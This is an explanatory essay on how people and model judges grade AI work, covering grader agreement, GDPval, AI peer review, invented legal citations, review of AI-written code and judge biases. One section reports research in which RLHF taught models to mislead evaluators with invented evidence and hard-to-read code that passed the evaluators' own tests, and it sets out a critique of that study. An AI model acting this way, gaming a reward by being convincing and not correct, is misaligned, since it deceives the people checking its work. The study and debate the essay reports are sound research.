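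By a rough calculation from the newspapers study, a reader who trusts every article Pangram labels human-written and rejects every one it labels AI-generated would still accept most of the articles with errors. Out of 1,000 articles, about 52 are AI-generated, and 21 of those contain an error. About 909 are human-written, and about 45 of those (5%) contain an error. The calculation leaves out the remaining articles, which are mixed and which the reviewers did not check. The reader therefore accepts 45 of the 66 flawed articles, a false acceptance rate of 68%. She also rejects 31 articles in which the reviewers would have found nothing wrong. Rejecting the AI-labeled articles raises the share of accepted articles without an error only from 93% to 95%.

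## Why do qualified graders disagree about free-form work?

The trained writers who judged the literary imitations agreed only moderately. Scientists, programmers and editors also disagree about work in their own fields, which limits how much anyone can learn from a single grade. Some of the disagreement depends on the kind of grade they have to give.

### One op-ed, graded three ways

Suppose an editor grades the op-ed that calls a rent cap "a tax on tenants who have not arrived yet" and gives it an overall score of 7 out of 10. Her score can reflect everything she notices, including qualities she can't easily describe. But it doesn't show whether she took marks off for a missing source or a weak ending. Editors also use scales differently, so one may give a 7 to a piece she thinks is excellent and another to a piece she would reject.

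She could use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted. Here are her marks for the op-ed, with the weights that two (invented) publications might choose:

| Criterion | Mark | Weight at a policy journal | Weight at a lively opinion page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims have sources | 25% | 40 | 10 |
| Conclusion follows from the claims | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Answers the best objection | 25% | 20 | 20 |
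| Prose | 90% | 10 | 50 |
| **Total out of 100** | | **42** | **64.5** |

With a rubric, two graders can see exactly where they differ. But the total still depends on how the items are weighted, so an op-ed with the same marks would fail at the journal and probably be printed on the opinion page. Anything the rubric's writers left out also goes unscored.

Professionals can't always write down what they want. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) interviewed four experts from leading fact-checking organisations. The experts wanted an article to explain the claim and the verdict accurately, give the claim's origin, and list sources that readers can check. The researchers turned these requirements into instructions for a writing system built on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. The system beat several others on every automatic measure, but professional fact-checkers still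 found its articles considerably worse than those by experts. Either the models followed the instructions badly or the instructions left out much of what makes an article good.

In a pairwise comparison, the editor reads two op-eds on rent control and picks the better one. This is often easier than choosing a number, and it doesn't matter whether she is a harsh marker. But the result depends on which op-eds are compared. An op-ed could be better than a dull one and still be unfit to print, and her choice alone doesn't show why she preferred it.

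### Agreement beyond luck

Graders who guess will sometimes agree, and kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two editors read the same 100 op-eds, each accepts half, and they agree on 70. If each had picked 50 at random, they would both have accepted about 25 and both rejected about 25, agreeing on about 50 by chance. Kappa is the agreement above chance as a share of the most that was possible, which here is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, or 40%.

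Most opinion pages reject far more than half of what they receive. Suppose instead that each editor accepts only 5 of the 100, and that they agree on 92. Chance agreement is now 0.05² + 0.95², or 0.905, and kappa is only 0.16. These editors agree more often than the first pair, but 91 of their 92 agreements are rejections, and they both accept only one op-ed.

### Carelessness, unclear criteria and taste

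Kappa measures how much graders disagree but not why. Three causes matter here, and they need different remedies.

One cause is carelessness. An editor who skims a piece at the end of the day may miss a wrong figure that she would have caught in the morning. Adding graders can fix this, because they tend to make mistakes on different pieces. Suppose every op-ed has a right verdict and each editor reaches it 82% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two such editors would agree on about 70 op-eds in 100, like the first pair above, and a majority vote of three would be right about 91% of the time.

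Editors may also be judging the op-ed by different criteria. If one considers whether it is true and the other whether subscribers will enjoy it, they can disagree even when both are careful. Adding graders only shows which criterion is more common. A better rubric can fix this by specifying which one to use.

Two editors may both check an op-ed's facts and judge how well it is argued, but still disagree because one likes a bold thesis and the other wants more qualifications. Neither a rubric nor more graders would remove this difference in taste. A rubric that awards points for qualifications will bring their scores closer, but the first editor will still find the op-ed timid. Polling 500 editors would give a good estimate of how many share her view, but it would not show that the others are wrong.

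Giving graders some of the same pieces again a few weeks later is a simple way to tell these causes apart. If an editor often reverses her own verdicts, much of the disagreement is carelessness. If she doesn't, she and her colleague can compare reasons, which should show whether they were answering different questions.

In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS ran a version of the experiment with whole committees. It sent about 10% of its submissions to two that worked independently. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. If each committee accepts a quarter of its papers, they agree on 75% of them, and kappa is only 0.33. Pooling several reviewers should have removed some of the carelessness, so unclear criteria and taste probably explain a good part of the remaining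 disagreement.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses pairwise comparison to grade models on professional work. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings. The list in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) includes software developers, editors, journalists, lawyers, nurses, pharmacists and private detectives.

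For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the expert's own finished work. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a printable guide to booking guest houses. Other experts reviewed each task about five times on average, and the writers revised it in response. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

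For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compared the models' work with the human expert's without being told which was which. They took almost two hours on average the first time they graded a task. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a tie and a win count as half agreement. Agreement averaged 71%. Random graders would average at least 50% on this measure, so the equivalent of kappa is at most about 0.42. The graders were experienced in the occupation whose work they judged, and they agreed about as much as the two editors who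 shared 70 verdicts out of 100.

In the first *GDPval* results, from September 2025, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest of the seven models. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* gives the top model's score as roughly 74%. OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These figures count ties as wins for the model, so a model exactly as good as the experts would score above 50%. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, it would score 60%, which is still far below 84.9%. The choice of grader also matters. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), for instance, reuses the tasks with a language model as the judge, and its scores may not match those human experts would give.

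A win rate also gives no idea of how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues gave a sample of GPT-5's losses to a new set of experts:

- About 23% of the new ratings favoured the model's work after all.
- Roughly half called it usable but weaker than the human's.
- About 29% called it bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

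For someone who can't tell these apart, the last group matters much more than the average.

### Would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, reported very different results a month after GDPval. It uses 240 finished freelance projects, most of them from professionals on the hiring site Upwork, including video games, product designs, architectural plans and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few long ones raised the average to nearly 29 hours.

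The AI agents got the client's brief and files. Trained evaluators then compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They accepted the best agent's work on 2.5% of the projects.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but dropped them because a design could technically meet every item and still fall below professional standards. Instead, the evaluators gave a single overall judgment with written reasons, and agreed more than 94% of the time. That is higher than the 71% on GDPval, but two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. The evaluators may have agreed because most of the work had obvious flaws. The percentage alone can't confirm this, and it is weak evidence of whether they would agree on borderline projects.

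Several differences help explain how agents could match experts nearly half the time on one benchmark and almost never on the other:

- **The work.** GDPval asks mostly for documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index has much more design, animation, audio and video, and relatively little writing or software, which models were already fairly good at.
- **The length.** Freelance projects were about four times as long on average. On GDPval itself, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer.
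- **The standard.** A grader can prefer a model's report despite a flaw if the human's report has a worse one. A client who ordered an animated advert won't accept one with no sound. An agent that gets each of ten essential parts right 70% of the time, independently, would finish only about 3% of its projects.

GDPval's instructions are also unusually detailed. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A non-expert's request is probably more like the short version, since she may not know which details matter.

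GDPval is the better guide for an op-ed or a short program because its tasks are more similar. The Remote Labor Index is more useful for judging the risk of handing over a whole project and using the result as it is. However, its 2.5% figure is a poor guide to current agents because it predates GPT-5.5 and later models.

### A good grade with wrong statements underneath

Kim and colleagues studied the separate judgments behind an overall grade. They recruited 45 scientists to assess reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' referees had written some of the reviews, and agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro had written the rest. Over 469 hours, the scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own fields. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether a correct one mattered, and whether one that mattered came with enough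 evidence.

They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper and said which AI reviewers were at least as good overall. GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the best human in 48.6% of these verdicts, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 59%. The figures for Claude and Gemini were just over 30%. The separate ratings were as follows:

| | Best human | GPT-5.2 | Worst human |
|---|---|---|---|
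| Correct | 92.3% | 86.2% | 79.1% |
| Importance, if correct (0 to 2) | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.30 |
| Enough evidence, if correct and of some importance | 92.2% | 97.1% | 89.7% |
| Top rating on all three | 48.2% | 60.0% | 36.2% |

About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong or unclear, compared with one in thirteen of the best human's. But its correct criticisms were more important and better supported, so its combined rating was still higher. The difference in correctness was only just statistically significant for GPT-5.2, but larger and clearer for the other two models.

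Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on who reads the review. Claude criticised a paper on air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models. This is a sensible objection in general, but the paper describes the correction and gives an equation for it. The paper's author would see the mistake at once and lose a few minutes. A journal editor from another field might ask for months of unnecessary work, or reject the paper. For her, one confident false statement could outweigh several good suggestions, and she couldn't detect it from the overall verdict or the combined rating.

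The combined rating also doesn't reflect how many useful criticisms each reviewer made. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms, while the best human made about ten on average. By a rough count from the study's totals, about 5.0 criticisms in the best human's review received top ratings on all three measures, compared with about 2.4 in GPT-5.2's. An author who wants as many useful comments as possible would still choose the human.

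The scientists often disagreed about correctness, even though it sounds like the least subjective of the three ratings. On 27 papers, two of them rated the same criticisms and agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time. Kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was only 0.28 because both called the great majority correct. If they called equally many wrong, those figures imply that when one scientist marked a criticism as wrong, the other did so only a little over a third of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which assumes less agreement by chance when verdicts are lopsided, and was 0.82. Both statistics are defensible, but kappa is more useful to anyone who mainly wants to know which criticisms are wrong.

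### Length and formatting

Graders also respond to how an answer looks. In the first GDPval results, experts liked Claude's layouts and slides, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Claude scored best on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 led. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, such as black squares in more than half of its PDFs. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to inspect its pages and check its work, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The instructions also asked for correct content, so formatting may not account for the whole gain.

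A client has good reason to care about black squares in a report, but choosing an answer because it is long and has headings and bullet points is more worrying. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank models by the votes of visitors, who ask a question and choose between answers from two unnamed models. Visitors who can't easily check the content may take length and tidy formatting as signs of care. Length also seems to have helped the chatbots that out-argued the debaters.

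Leaderboards can correct for style with a statistical model of the votes. A simple version is

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + c·d))

where a and b are the strengths of the two models, d is how much longer A's answer is, and c is the effect of length on votes. Similar terms can cover headings, lists and bold type. The same two models meet on many questions, and sometimes A's answer is the longer and sometimes B's. That variation makes it possible to estimate c separately from a and b. The leaderboard then ranks the models by strength alone, as if their answers had all been equally long.

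Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, which corresponds to 0.41 in the exponent. If A's usual extra length accounts for 0.30 of that, the remaining 0.11 means A would win about 53% of votes between answers of equal length.

The correction can go too far. A longer answer may win because it covers a case the shorter one missed, and the formula would wrongly count some of that advantage as style. Rubrics can also favor longer answers, which have more chances to meet each criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports length-adjusted scores for HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, on which Astra gets 63.4%.

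Astra may have lost votes by being brief. Artificial Analysis (2026) found it about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on an adapted version of GDPval, which means graders would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took about half as many steps per task as Sol, and OpenAI says it trained Astra to leave out unnecessary information. The ranking doesn't show whether Astra's work was less thorough or just shorter.

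Someone choosing between two op-ed drafts can avoid part of this problem without statistics. She can ask for both at the same length, paste them into the same plain format and remove any headings before she reads them.

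## How do fluent wrong answers get past readers, and what does it cost?

The experts who graded models' work for GDPval knew the occupation, had a human's version for comparison, and spent almost two hours reaching their first verdict on a task. Most people who use a model have one answer and a few minutes, so they tend to judge the answer by how well it reads.

### Why good writing misleads

Judging content by its prose works reasonably well when the writer is a person. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of correct exam essays read smoothly but only 40% of wrong ones do. Smooth writing then doubles the odds that an essay is correct. For a model's essays, the figures might be 99% and 98%, so smooth writing would raise the odds by only about 1%. A reader who learned to judge writing from people will treat a model's smooth prose as much stronger evidence of correctness than it is.

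A student who hasn't done the reading is usually vague where a detail belongs, or uses a technical term slightly wrongly. A model's mistakes often lack these signs because it has learned the form of expert writing from a huge number of examples. The invented citation "Harlow v. Meridian Airways (2011)" looks just like a citation of a real case. When a lawyer cites a case, a reader can reasonably assume it exists, because inventing one takes nerve and could end a career. But a model can invent one without anybody intending to deceive.

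### Confidence in readable text

Length has a similar effect to polish. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

An older study showed that readers with experience in the subject can still miss errors. In *Who Answers It Better?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT answered questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. About half of the answers contained errors, and the programmers who judged them missed the errors roughly four times in ten. The error rate is now only of historical interest because the model was an early one, but the rate at which programmers missed errors may still be relevant, since it depends partly on the readers.

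Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, measured what people do with a readable draft, which is more informative than asking how much they trust it. They asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit three abstracts each, the summaries at the top of scientific papers. Some participants got the originals from published papers, and others got versions GPT-4o had written from the papers' content. Each participant could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted an edited abstract, so they had a reason to take care.

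When participants didn't know who had written the abstracts, they changed an average of 310 characters in the human versions and about 63 fewer in the AI ones. They rated the AI text as more readable (73 out of 100, compared with 68) and were more confident in their edits to it. The difference in confidence shrank by roughly half once the analysis controlled for readability. Participants with doctorates, however, edited the AI text more. They may have recognised habits that less experienced writers took for quality.

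The editors who made fewer changes were not necessarily fooled, since the AI drafts may have needed less work. Reviewers accepted 71% of the edited AI abstracts and 73% of the edited human ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one, not with the paper itself, so their acceptance is weak evidence of accuracy.

Telling participants that a draft came from AI did not make them edit more, so a label alone seems to be a poor substitute for checking. If anything, they edited slightly less, though reviewers accepted somewhat more of the results (77%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance).

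### Training a model on people's verdicts

Readers' habits can also affect the models, because developers train models on what people approve of. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers or choose between pairs of them. People are too slow and expensive to score every answer, so a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Training then favours answers that the reward model scores highly, just as training on coding tests favours programs that pass.

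Training on human ratings works well if the raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. If they can't, they rate a convincing wrong answer as highly as a right one, and training may teach the model to be convincing rather than correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers.

In the first, a reading task, a model received a question about a long text, chose one of two possible answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They had the text, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes about 15 minutes to read, so they had to search it for the relevant passage and otherwise rely on the model's argument.

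In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program for a contest-style problem. Ten students who knew Python well had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Hidden tests, an average of 34 per problem, determined the official verdict. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues used three kinds of reward. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another on the votes of visitors to Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This rule predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did.

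After RLHF, evaluators approved of more answers in all three settings, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more often correct. The false acceptance rate rose sharply:

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

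The comparison uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so harder questions can't explain the rise. In the first setting, evaluators' error rate across both right and wrong answers rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

### What the evaluators missed

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained models. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes either way. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF (71% to 90%, depending on the setting), so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people. But the programming task had only ten evaluators, and its result is barely statistically significant.

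Before RLHF, the reading model's bad arguments were often easy to spot. It might defend answer A for several sentences and then conclude that B was right, or invent evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After RLHF, its arguments consistently supported one answer, and its invented evidence looked relevant. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator gave them as a reason for agreeing with the wrong answer.

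After RLHF, the model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate parts and more tangled logic. Evaluators had trouble following them and relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program the model wrote for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, yet it was easier to reject because its clear layout showed where the mistake was. A non-expert who can't read code always has to rely on tests.

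Wen and colleagues also trained models with the correct verdicts as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers fooled people far less often than those of the models trained on flawed rewards. The flaws in the reward therefore seem to have caused most of the harm.

### The stories the model never saw

In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute Wen and colleagues' description of their method as a standard RLHF pipeline. They had meant to build on the experiment, and at first they reproduced its training result, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, either A or B depending on the run.

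They looked through the code and found that it cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the model. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to settle the question. For 86% to 89% of the stories, GPT-4o judged that it did not. The model answering the questions could therefore usually only guess and argue for its guess.

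The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the argument but not the story, so it had to score the argument by how plausible it sounded. Chandna and colleagues say that the paper does not mention these choices, though a table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story.

They then reran the setting that used Chatbot Arena votes and gave both models the full story, which required a newer language model that could take in longer texts. They also changed the instructions to make the model reason before answering and to tell the reward model which quotations were genuine. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

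To find out which change mattered, they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the full stories. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the new instructions was enough to remove that part of the original result, which suggests that it was fragile.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not rerun the other reading setting or the programming task, partly because each run took eight expensive chips about three days. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task.

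Chandna and colleagues published a reply from the original researchers with their critique. In it, the researchers say they deliberately built flaws into the reward to imitate human judges who are short of time and can't check a long text. They still call the deception unintended because they never rewarded the model for deceiving people or gave it examples of deception. They add that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that companies without the resources of the leading laboratories may do the same.

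The reply is reasonable about the reward model. Rushed raters are known to skip the source, and withholding the story from the reward model imitates that fairly well. The reply is less convincing about the cut stories, because raters' lack of time wouldn't prevent the model from reading the text. A developer who found that the model couldn't see the text it was being asked about would normally fix that.

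### What is left of the result

The critique doesn't undermine the measurements of people. Evaluators who had the whole text and money at stake still accepted about two-thirds of the trained reading model's wrong answers. The experiment shows that training can make wrong answers more convincing if the reward depends on plausibility and the model has little chance of being right. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or how large the effect would be. Both models were small and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

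The critique is also inconclusive, because the rerun measured how often the model was right, but nobody checked whether people could spot its remaining mistakes. Those could be just as convincing as before. By the formula for an imperfect check, a reader might still be better off on average even if she became worse at catching each error. Suppose she accepts 95% of right answers, and her false acceptance rate rises from 47% to 70%, as in the original study. If accuracy also rises from 49% to 72%, the share of right answers among those she accepts goes up from 66% to 78%.

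Chandna and colleagues accept the general worry. They write that training on the reactions of ordinary users, rather than hired raters, has already led to misleading behaviour in real products.

The figures from before RLHF may be more useful than the later ones to someone judging a model's answer today. Practised readers and programmers, trained for the task and paid for accuracy, accepted more than 40% of wrong arguments and 30% of wrong programs from a weak model that had not yet been trained to win human approval. There is little reason to expect a hurried non-expert to do better.

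### Invented cases in court

The best-documented examples of fluent errors getting past a professional reader come from lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, a lawyer used ChatGPT and submitted case law that did not exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists it with later decisions from around the world and records any sanction or fine.

The list has grown quickly. An early description of it, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, gives 121 cases. By late December 2025 there were about 712, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives 1,545 as of 4 June 2026, more than double the December figure. Judges complain that the fake citations distract them from the merits of the cases.

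Consultants have made the same mistake. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee to the Australian government for a report that contained invented references. An academic who knew the field had noticed them after the government published it. Newspapers have printed invented quotations too.

These errors were expensive mainly because nobody checked the citations in time. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute or two whether a case exists. The lawyers knew how to do this, and presumably didn't because they saw no reason to doubt the citations.

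### Why a list of incidents gives no error rate

It is tempting to read 1,545 cases as a measure of how often models invent citations, or the growth of the list as a sign that they are getting worse. The list supports neither conclusion. The number of recorded cases is the product of three unknown quantities:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with an invented citation × share of those that someone catches and records

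Suppose lawyers and litigants wrote 50,000 filings with AI, 6% contained an invented citation, and half of those ended up on the list. The list would then have 1,500 cases. It would have the same number if they wrote 3 million filings with AI, 0.5% contained an invented citation, and one in ten of those ended up on the list, even though the error rate would be one-twelfth as high.

The list's growth is just as ambiguous, because it could continue even if models improved. More lawyers may be using AI, or more judges and opposing lawyers may be checking citations now that they have heard of the problem. Charlotin also offers an automated checker, which should help people find more cases.

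According to its own description, the database tracks legal decisions about invented content rather than all fake citations. An error is listed only if the lawyer misses it, someone else notices it, and it leads to a decision that Charlotin hears about.

An incident list contains mostly the errors that were easiest to check, and the most convincing errors are the least likely to appear on it. It is easy to prove that a cited case was invented, so that error is likely to be listed once someone looks. If a brief cites a real case but subtly misstates what the court held, the judge may miss the error or mistake it for ordinary advocacy.

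To measure a hallucination rate, someone has to check every answer in a known set. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that reports hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools. These tools look up documents before they answer, which should reduce hallucinations. They have probably changed since the tests.

### Twice as much code

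Records of faulty software are even less complete than records of faulty briefs. Companies seldom publish the code that caused an outage, let alone say whether a model wrote it. Some faults don't look like failures, such as the merged patches that were supposed to make software faster but didn't. A better approach is to track everything one company produces.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, did this at a software firm with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed changes to shared code, which colleagues normally review before accepting. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

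Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and by the end the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. It is less certain how much of the doubling AI caused. The main estimate by He and colleagues is a 46% increase for each developer, but two other methods give average increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero.

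The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly, when it should have risen if a lot of fluent but faulty code had been getting into the product. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, and unlike a list of incidents, it measures how common the problems are.

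But a reversal, like a court decision, happens only when someone notices a problem. People will notice a crash that affects customers, but they may not notice that a report is wrong by 2%. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects, incidents and how easy the code is to maintain, and they claim only that quality didn't drop suddenly. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but the data can't show whether developers were fixing old faults they finally had time for or new ones that AI introduced.

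The total number of pull requests also tripled, because the firm had more active developers. Even at a constant error rate, that means three times as many mistakes for somebody to find. The number of people reviewing code grew only by half, and their habits changed:

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
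| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

So nearly a third of changes got no human review. The firm still had engineers who understood the product and customers who would complain if it broke. A non-expert who asks for a single program has few of these protections, so a low reversal rate at this company shouldn't reassure her much.

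Reviewers elsewhere seem to be stretched as well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI ended without explicit review. Contributors with little standing in a project got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

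Some of this may be sensible, since a one-line correction to a manual doesn't need much review. But the records can't distinguish a reviewer who read every line and found no fault from one who glanced at tidy code and approved it, because both leave an approval without comment.

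## Can a language model be trusted to grade?

At the software firm whose reviewers fell behind, AI came to review most of the code as well as write it. Researchers and companies also use language models to grade language model output when they have too few experts to score every answer. A model used this way is called a model judge, and it is faster and cheaper than an expert. A non-expert can also use one, by pasting an answer into a second chatbot and asking whether it is correct.

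### How a model judge works

Suppose a publisher has 1,000 model-written op-eds and wants a judge to grade them. Whoever sets it up has to make five decisions:

1. What to tell the judge about the job, for instance that it should assess the argument and ignore the length.
2. What standard to supply. This can be a rubric, a reference answer (a solution that somebody trusts) or nothing at all.
3. Whether to show it one op-ed at a time or two side by side.
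4. What kind of verdict to ask for, such as pass or fail, a score from 1 to 6, or the better of two.
5. How to combine the verdicts into a pass rate, an average or a ranking, possibly after running several judges.

The judge can also give reasons. These may show that a verdict is silly, but they are also fluent text that somebody has to check.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) turns the decisions involved in using a model as a judge into a checklist of 45 questions, including what the criteria miss and what harm a wrong result could do. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of text-generation papers, which found that fewer than 8% of those using a model judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

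### Where the 80% figure comes from

The evidence usually cited for model judges is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It compared GPT-4's verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers with about 3,000 expert votes and 3,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

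Those votes recorded which answer people preferred on requests such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. Visitors who can't check an answer may vote for the more confident one, and a judge with the same weakness would make the same choice. So a judge can agree with people often on chat and still have a high false acceptance rate on specialist work, where the confident answer may be wrong.

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, it accepted a wrong answer as correct. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers misled it. Asking it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut them to 3.

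*JudgeBench* (2024) tests language models as judges on pairs of answers, one objectively correct and one not. A judge built on GPT-4o scored 56.57%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. GPT-4o is old, and current models would do much better on the same questions. But they may still be unable to answer an expert's question whose answers they are asked to judge.

### What sways a judge

Language models make some grading errors that have nothing to do with subject knowledge. The easiest to demonstrate is a preference for whichever answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 each question twice to get two similar answers, then had language models judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 24%. When GPT-4 was inconsistent, it usually favoured the first answer. The test was hard because the two answers were often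 close in quality.

The remedy for order bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. If the judge gives probabilities, an evaluator can average them instead. For example, if the judge gives op-ed A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 60%.

To test whether model judges prefer longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, with no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 2. The statistical correction that leaderboards use for length also works on a judge's verdicts.

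It is harder to establish whether judges favour their own writing. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so Zheng and colleagues drew no conclusion. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) uses a better test. It measures how much higher a judge scores models from its own family than other models, then compares this gap with an unrelated judge's gap on the same answers. If the family's answers really are better, both judges should show the gap.

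Later research links a model's preference for its own writing to how familiar the text is to the model, and not only to who wrote it. Choosing a judge from a different company is still sensible, but it may not be enough if the two companies' models write alike.

Leniency is the bias that matters most to someone who relies on the verdict. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured it by having ten recent models grade 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to very difficult questions. The judges were also given the correct answers, so they mainly had to decide whether two answers matched. They were right 96.5% of the time on average.

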